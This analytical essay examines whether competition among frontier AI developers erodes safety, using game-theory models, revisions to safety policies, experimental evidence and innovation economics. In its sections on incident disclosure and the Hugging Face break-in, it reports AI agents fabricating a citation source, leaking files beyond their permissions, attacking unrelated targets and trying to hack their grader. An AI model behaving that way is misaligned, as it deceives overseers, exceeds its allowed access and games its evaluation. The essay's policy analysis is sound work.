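Zvi attributed the fall in Anthropic's quarterly growth from 145 to 45 per cent to several unpopular models, a strong rival model from OpenAI and problems over data retention. None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk. In at least one case, Anthropic lost a customer's goodwill because of a safety limit. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) recounts that the company refused to relax its restrictions on military use and ended up in a contracting dispute and a court fight with the government.

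Large buyers could do more than small ones to reward safety. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither is tied to a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A customer of that size could threaten to leave unless it sees safety tests, but it could also use that threat to demand faster or cheaper models.

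Buyers will find it harder to judge a model's safety than its capability. A company can try out a model on its own work in an afternoon, but it cannot observe how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one developer's models have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a rival's have a 0.1 per cent chance. There is still about a 99 per cent chance that neither causes one that year, in which case customers would see identical records. Outside tests could reveal some of the difference, but even a buyer who knew both figures would have reason to pay only for preventing the harm it would suffer itself.

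### How quickly safe practices spread

The race to the top also requires rivals to copy good practices before the danger arrives. One practice that spread is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, according to its *voluntary commitments* page. Meta published a comparable framework 17 months later. That is a long time in a business where most revenue comes from models less than six months old. A company that hasn't yet adopted a practice can still cause the catastrophe the practice is meant to prevent.

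It is also hard to know why a rival adopted a practice. Dubach points out that developers may have similar safety policies because they all faced the same pressure from regulators. A practice that spread before any government asked for it would be better evidence for Amodei's argument. Embedded evaluators don't provide that evidence, because Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September 2026, the same month the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry.

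The evidence on recruitment is also mixed. The website The State of AI describes a researcher named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and later left. Coxon called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. A good reputation can evidently attract staff, who can then judge the company's practices much better than a customer can. But a disappointed employee has to find a safer developer to move to.

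### When rivals hold back out of fear

Developers might also restrain themselves without any reward from customers or recruits, if each fears a catastrophe and can see what the other is doing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it rises above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, and this risk may grow as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the risk immediately, because existing models remain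 too capable until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* and stay out of danger. Their profits grow at *g*(α − β), and for each unit of current profit the whole future stream is worth

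*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster but they leave the threshold behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, λ, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, changing risk does. Racing is then worth

*R* = 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, so that *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ. Rearranging gives the condition

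λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger that both firms avoid by slowing down together, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate their results with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, in arbitrary units of time. With these values, the condition requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5. The table compares three levels of danger.

| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
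|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Only pacing |

At 0.9, pacing is worth about 16 per cent more to both firms. It can also be an equilibrium if their capabilities are public, because each firm knows that if it speeds up, its rival will race. But racing is also an equilibrium, so the firms may race even though both would prefer to pace.

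A firm that slows down alone doesn't get the benefit of joint pacing. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. They calculate that the leader's future is worth 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader prefers to race because pacing avoids danger only briefly and gives up its lead.

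Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the danger is high enough for the leader to slow down whatever its rival does. Slowing from full speed to *g* reduces the leader's growth by (1 − *g*)α. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down, so β doesn't affect the choice. The leader slows down alone if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a threshold of 1 in the example. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

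The width of this middle range is (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with β, the damage a rival's progress does. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, joint pacing becomes worthwhile at a hazard of only 0.1, but racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1. Firms that take a lot of business from each other therefore have more to gain from slowing down together, but they still can't count on it happening.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms have to slow down less. If *g* rises to 0.8, the two boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Starting early also matters. If the hazard is 0.9 at every distance above the threshold, the formulas imply that two level firms do better to keep racing once they have raced beyond the threshold for more than about 0.12 units of time. A pause would leave them exposed to the danger until safety caught up, and they would lose growth while they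 waited.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, developers use new AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, and its rival learns of the capability only at deployment. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead, which it keeps even if its rival races in response.

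With the hazard fixed at 0.9, joint pacing is still worth 0.40. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, secret racing is worth 0.38 if the lag is 0.3 units of time, so a firm does better to keep pacing. If the lag is a full unit, secret racing is worth 0.41, and pacing breaks down. The break-even lag is about 0.61. When the effective hazard is at least 1, pacing can survive any lag, because even a large secret lead does not make up for the danger. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, transparency cannot help, because the firms would rather race anyway.

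Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag before rivals learn of a firm's progress by reporting it before a release. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In their model, a firm can benefit from committing to such openness, because its rival then has less reason to fear a secret race.

Both firms in the model know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it, but real developers disagree about both. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 expects to gain more from racing, even if its rival believes it is 0.9. The model also has only two firms, whereas more than two developers now trade the lead.

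Anthropic behaves like a firm in the middle range. As Zvi reads the prospectus, the company will host embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

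## Have AI developers kept their safety standards under competitive pressure?

Leading developers began putting their safety promises in writing in 2023, before their models were dangerous enough to test them. Several of the promises have changed since. Companies may revise a promise because they have learned more about the risks, are responding to politicians or regret careless drafting, so a change alone does not show that rivals caused it. But in February 2026, Anthropic openly cited its competitors as a reason for changing its own promises.

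### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could build a model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in support of a British government proposal, called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

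Anthropic's 2023 policy also barred it from lowering a model's safety level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic could lower the level if the world became better defended, for instance against biological attack.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic still committed to pausing training until its security was good enough, and to deleting a model's trained parameters if nothing else would contain the risk. But a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

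That reasoning is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from one model without safeguards gains little from a second. But each poorly contained AI system is one more that could escape, whatever the others do.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter alone. The company calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research.

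Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains two promises to delay, both of which apply only to a "highly capable" model. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
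- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In terms of the earlier stag hunt, Anthropic has promised to be cautious if it can see that its rivals are cautious, or if it is too far ahead for them to matter. Neither promise covers the case where several developers are closely matched and at least one is careless or too secretive to judge. With three companies taking turns in the lead, that case seems more likely than either of the others. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause.

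When Anthropic dropped the old promise, it wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind, but that this situation was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The rewrite dropped an open-ended promise whose cost Anthropic could not predict, but it kept the safeguards the company already had. Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to introduce its third level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. These safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, have been in use since May 2025. The new policy also requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

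### Clauses about less careful rivals

Ten months earlier, in an April 2025 update to its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had written that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to AiNews, OpenAI could do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment, made sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remained more protective than the rest of the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

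The conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match competitors. But if every developer adopted it, each could lower its safety standards along with those of the least careful company, as long as its own stayed slightly higher. The requirement not to increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each developer would judge for itself whether its contribution to that risk was meaningful.

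In May 2026, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and in September it was still using it to assess a new model, Astra. By then the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

Google DeepMind also connects its precautions to what others do, but less directly. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the company's 2025 policy, quotes it as calling frontier safety a "global public good" and saying that safeguards work best when the whole industry adopts them. That gives Google a reason to want common rules, and perhaps a reason to do less without them, but Google does not say in the quoted passage that it will relax its standards. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.1 of the framework in a post that it later updated. Since April 2026, the framework has tracked an additional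 set of capability levels in some areas.

Conditions for stopping were common before Anthropic's rewrite. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' policies. Nine contained conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development. Among the five frontier developers, only xAI had no condition for halting development. These counts don't show how many companies would stop if their conditions were met.

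### Shorter reviews and late disclosures

The Decoder noted reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4, as the models of premature release would predict. OpenAI said it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. Automation can shorten a review without making it worse, but it could also miss dangers that an expert with more time would find, so the length of the reviews alone doesn't show whether their quality fell.

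Anthropic has admitted to smaller lapses. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) records that in 2024 it finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests also omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as giving it several attempts or having it reason step by step. This omission matters more than the delay because a test without those techniques can make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk.

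Companies have been much slower to disclose incidents. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI revealed six incidents on 16 September 2026. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find the public data it needed for a test, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that file as its source. In another, from April 2026, agents told to use only local files shared those files through a public link. The public learned of these two incidents eleven and five months after they happened. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late.

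No industry standard required faster disclosure, but these delays weakened two of the forces that are supposed to make competition safe. Customers did not know about the accidents when choosing a developer, and rivals did not know to check their own systems for the same faults.

Reports about OpenAI's safety staff are harder to assess. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded in July 2026 the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

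### What restraint has cost

Anthropic gave up a valuable customer in early 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In response, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks.

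OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Critics replied that its agreement still allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens. The two companies may therefore have set different limits, and OpenAI's quick replacement of Anthropic does not prove that OpenAI lowered a standard to win the contract. The episode does show that one company's refusal can achieve little when the customer has another supplier. Anthropic kept its own models out of uses it considered unacceptable, but it could not stop the military from buying a frontier model.

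Anthropic also benefited somewhat from its refusal. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Axios. But the dispute had been front-page news, and customers rarely hear about a developer's other precautions.

Developers have also limited sales by releasing models in stages. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A staged release gives defenders time to repair their systems, but costs the developer some revenue from customers who are still waiting. It doesn't necessarily slow development, because the company can still use the model internally and train the next one.

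### July to September 2026

The Hugging Face break-in, which became public in July, gave developers a much stronger reason to slow down. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

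OpenAI announced its response on 18 August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepted the pause and the added overhead while Anthropic and Google were free to continue at full speed.

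The company was responding both to the break-in and to its own conclusion that Astra might reach the highest danger level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached this level, called Critical. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as on release. OpenAI therefore acknowledged that its model had crossed a threshold that brought burdensome requirements, although it was rewriting the framework that set them.

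Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, resigned during this period. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
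2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the second and third depend on other people. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make models more reliable and easier to control.

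Under Anthropic's own policy, its promises to delay apply once automation doubles the speed of AI progress, or once models can replace the company's researchers. The drastic acceleration Amodei describes in the essay sounds close to the first condition, but Anthropic decides whether that condition has been met.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI signalled support for a slowdown. President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks resisted, arguing that the industry did not need new laws to be safe. OpenAI then published a framework for disclosing incidents sooner, along with the six cases from its own records. Its new head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that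 OpenAI said in a separate post that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it could be done safely. All five frontier developers also signed the White House accord that month.

These statements did not lead to an obvious pause in releases. By the end of November, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released new leading models. That is weak evidence against pacing, because a company can release a model it trained months earlier while slowing work on the next. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it had paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it met safety standards. Despite the delay, GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI level with the leaders that month.

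Investors have strong reasons to want such delays kept short. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Developers must earn that money back, partly by keeping customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. Mills also reports doubts about the independence of outside evaluators, some of whom have close ties to the industry and share funders with it. Embedded evaluators will provide better evidence of whether companies keep their promises only if they are free to report broken ones.

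### People playing an AI race

The companies' records cannot show what a developer would have done if its rival had behaved differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online for an experiment. Each person played a company racing one other company to develop a technology.

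In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players also received an immediate payoff, which was 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied shared it.

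The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher the risk of a setback, which would cost a winning or tied player everything earned in the race. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 per cent risk.

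The prize was so large that even a small lead was extremely valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player could win the whole prize of 100 by choosing Unsafe once. Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent, that single choice carried a risk of only 10 per cent. The player could expect about 99, compared with 59 if both players always chose Safe and tied. But if both always chose Unsafe under that maximum, each could expect only about 7.

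Players often chose Unsafe in all three groups, including the most dangerous one. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with a 90 per cent maximum than with 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, also did not predict their choices.

A rival's last move was a much better predictor. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, those whose rival had chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. Trailing also mattered, but less reliably. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It disappeared or slightly reversed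 for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival.

These patterns fit a race to the bottom. They came from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their main predictions failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more cautiously people would play without one. It also left out harm to others, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Real developers would have even less reason to be careful if others bore part of the harm, although they also have staff, regulators and reputations to consider.

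### Reasons other than competition

Anthropic has loosened several parts of its policy without mentioning rivals. The table sets some of those changes beside the February 2026 rewrite.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests |
| October 2024 | Early signs that a model can copy itself lead to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The ability is less dangerous at this level than the company had thought |
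| March 2025 | No promise to design tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Third-level security need not stop sophisticated insiders | The main dangers at this level do not depend on insiders stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Promises to delay depend on competitors | Rivals, ambiguous tests, politics, and safeguards too demanding for one company |
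| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | The company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive |

Better knowledge plausibly explains most of the earlier changes. A rushed test can be worse than a later one, and a company learns which attackers matter only by studying them. But the changes of March and May 2025 came shortly before Anthropic first put its third-level safeguards into use. That timing fits both better knowledge and self-interest, because people often discover a rule's flaws when they have to apply it, which is also when they have most to gain from relaxing it.

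The original promise to pause was also badly drafted, because it depended on ability levels that Anthropic could not measure clearly. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had introduced its third-level safeguards anyway as a precaution. Uncertainty can therefore lead a company to strengthen its safeguards, so it does not by itself explain why Anthropic weakened the promise.

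A company might also be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from the most capable state hackers. RAND considered its strictest security standard "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably need help from national security agencies. Even a company with no rivals could not meet that standard alone, but it could pause until the standard became achievable, as the 2023 policy required, and lose only time and revenue. Bad drafting made a long pause more likely, but Anthropic was less willing to accept one because, with rivals close behind, it expected to lose its influence over the technology as well as time and revenue.

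Political pressure is harder to separate from competition. Anthropic complained that governments had moved slowly on safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Part of that shift comes from the race between the United States and China, so competition between states may weaken a developer's standards even without pressure from a rival company. The Pentagon dispute took place at about the same time as the rewrite, but Anthropic did not give it as a reason. The company also kept its limits on military use while loosening its promise to pause.

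Anthropic's new policy could eventually provide a clearer test. The company has promised that if it gains a secure lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can show that the risk is contained. If it then went ahead without showing this, it could not cite pressure from a close rival as the reason.

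## How much does AI innovation depend on competition?

The rivalry that made Anthropic unwilling to pause alone may also be why AI models improve quickly and why last year's best capabilities cost much less today. If so, restricting competition would reduce those gains. Economists were debating how much innovation depends on competition long before frontier AI developers existed.

### Arrow, Schumpeter and the threat of entry

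In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a company earns after an invention with what it earned before. Suppose a new product would bring in 100 a year and cost the equivalent of 70 a year to develop. A monopolist that already earns 60 a year from an older product would gain only 40 by replacing it, so it does not develop the new one. A newcomer that earns nothing today would gain the full 100, so it develops it.

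Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies were responsible for much of the most visible progress. If rivals copy every invention immediately, prices fall to the cost of production and nobody recovers the money spent on research, so companies need a period of market power to make research worthwhile. Schumpeter also thought large companies could pay for research more easily. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, considers this point weaker now that young companies can raise venture capital.

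A monopolist may also innovate to keep a newcomer out. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace this argument to a 1982 paper by Gilbert and Newbery. Suppose a monopolist would earn 100 if it developed a new product itself. If a newcomer developed it instead, the product would not capture the whole market, so the newcomer would earn 50 and the monopolist would still earn 20. Developing the product is therefore worth 80 to the monopolist and only 50 to the newcomer. The monopolist loses this incentive if the law bars newcomers, as it would if only one company were licensed to develop frontier AI.

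Shapiro thinks Arrow's and Schumpeter's views on innovation are compatible. Companies have most reason to innovate when a better product would win customers from rivals and when they can keep enough of the resulting profit. A protected monopolist has no rivals to win customers from, and a company whose rivals copy it instantly can't keep enough of the profit.

### The inverted U

Too little competition could therefore reduce innovation, and so could too much. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for this pattern in 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, across 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited often by later patents, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Patents rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U.

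The curve peaks at a margin of about 5 per cent, close to the median industry. According to Aghion and colleagues' equation, an industry with a 10 per cent margin produces about 36 per cent fewer weighted patents than it would at the peak, and one with no margin about 44 per cent fewer. Innovation can itself change profit margins, so they also isolated the effect of competition by using reforms that had little to do with innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, and the curve barely changed.

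To explain the pattern, they modelled industries of two companies that are either level or one step apart. Strong competition leaves level companies with little profit, so each does more research to get ahead. A company that is behind does less, because drawing level would earn it little. Let π be the leader's profit and *h* the rate at which a laggard catches up by free copying. Competition, Δ, runs from 0.5, when level companies collude fully, to 1, when they compete all their profits away. A level company's research rate is

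*n* = √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*,

and a laggard's is

√(*h*² + *n*² + 2π) − *h* − *n*.

The table uses invented values of 0.5 for π and 0.35 for *h*. Total innovation includes the steps that laggards take by copying.

| Competition (Δ) | Research by each level company | Research by a laggard | Share of time level | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 45% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 33% | 0.82 |
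| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 28% | 0.81 |

As competition increases, companies with equally advanced technology do more research, so one takes the lead sooner. The industry then spends more of its time with one company behind, and that company has less incentive to do research. Past a certain point, this loss outweighs the extra research that companies do when they are even.

The model also predicts that competition matters more where companies are closely matched, and the British data fit this prediction. Frontier AI developers are very closely matched. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) put Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of one another in March on a leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. Under the standard chess rating formula, a 22-point gap means voters prefer the top company's model to the fourth's about 53 per cent of the time. But in the economic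 model, the leader does no research because, if it advanced, the laggard would automatically copy its previous step, whereas real AI leaders work hard to stay ahead.

Later studies disagree about the curve. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, possibly because they were less closely matched than British ones. Griffith (who worked on the 2005 study) and Van Reenen cite Spanish research that found a positive relationship and Swiss, Dutch and French research that supports the inverted U. They think the curve has held up reasonably well, and that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. They also describe evidence for both Arrow and Schumpeter. Innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but companies in prosecuted American cartels had innovated more while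 colluding, apparently because they had more money.

Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the British data and found the inverted U again, with a probability above 99 per cent. But he kept the original assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and warned that the result depends on it. He also doubted that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition. They would be especially poor for frontier AI, where developers keep many advances secret and spend heavily before revenue arrives. The British curve therefore cannot show whether AI has too much or too little competition for innovation.

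### Why AI has become cheaper

AI prices offer more direct evidence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

The paper separates the effects of better technology and shrinking profit margins by comparing price falls across all models with those for open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. If prices fall faster across all models, shrinking profit margins probably explain the difference. The table gives the annual fall in price from each cause.

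| Cause | Graduate-level science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| All causes multiplied together | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplication into a sum, thinner profit margins account for about 9 per cent of the fall for science and 37 per cent for mathematics. These shares are rough, because the error range for the total fall in mathematics alone runs from 5-fold to 26-fold. They may also understate the role of competition, since a developer that fears losing customers has a reason to look for cheaper algorithms as well as cut its margin.

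Prices fell only for abilities that earlier models already had. The cost of running the best model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. About half the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per test, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering. The apparent innovation therefore came partly from more computing power and partly from better ideas.

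### Releases, leaders and open models

The leading AI model now changes much more often. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, GPT-4 stayed first for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for much more than three months.

Releases have also become more frequent. Anthropic took 16 weeks to follow Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but only six weeks to follow Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's release dates. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released leading models within eleven days in November 2025, and on 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day. New chips alone would not explain such close timing, which suggests that the companies were watching each other. But a company can divide the same progress into smaller releases, so the number of releases is a poor measure of how fast the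 technology improves.

Customers can switch to whichever developer is ahead. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that business technology teams avoid long commitments to one model to keep that option, and that Anthropic reached its 2026 revenue target of $30 billion a year eight months early. A company can evidently profit from a good model even if rivals catch up within months, so both of Shapiro's conditions for innovation seem to hold.

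Rapid growth in computing power makes it hard to say how much of the progress in AI competition caused. Investment by the largest data-centre companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). More chips do not guarantee a better model. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Companies buy chips partly because their rivals do, so competition accounts for some of the growth in computing power, but nobody has observed what a monopolist would have done over the same years.

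Most overall measures show the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones widening since 2024 or 2025, although it is often said to be closing. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model's lead on a leaderboard that ranks models by votes grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half.

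A British government institute found that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity and were closing the gap, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that the newest open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic made its fortune. An open model can compete seriously without matching the leader, because many customers need only a model that is good enough for their work.

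### What would survive under each regime

Competition may make AI more capable sooner, cheaper, and more widely available, and lead developers to try several independent approaches. Setting minimum safety rules would affect these benefits differently from licensing only one developer.

Under a floor, a better model still wins customers, so developers keep most of their reason to improve. A company with the only licence would have the weak incentive that Arrow described and no newcomer to keep out, although foreign rivals might still push it to improve. Shapiro discusses a 2004 case where American regulators allowed a merger between the only two companies researching enzyme replacement for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. He argues that regulators should presume such a merger slows innovation unless the companies show otherwise, for instance because they have complementary skills. Licensing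 only one American frontier developer would remove four rivals instead of one, but it could also pool the companies' chips and researchers and avoid duplicated training runs. Supporters of pacing would count slower progress as a benefit, provided that safety research did not slow equally.

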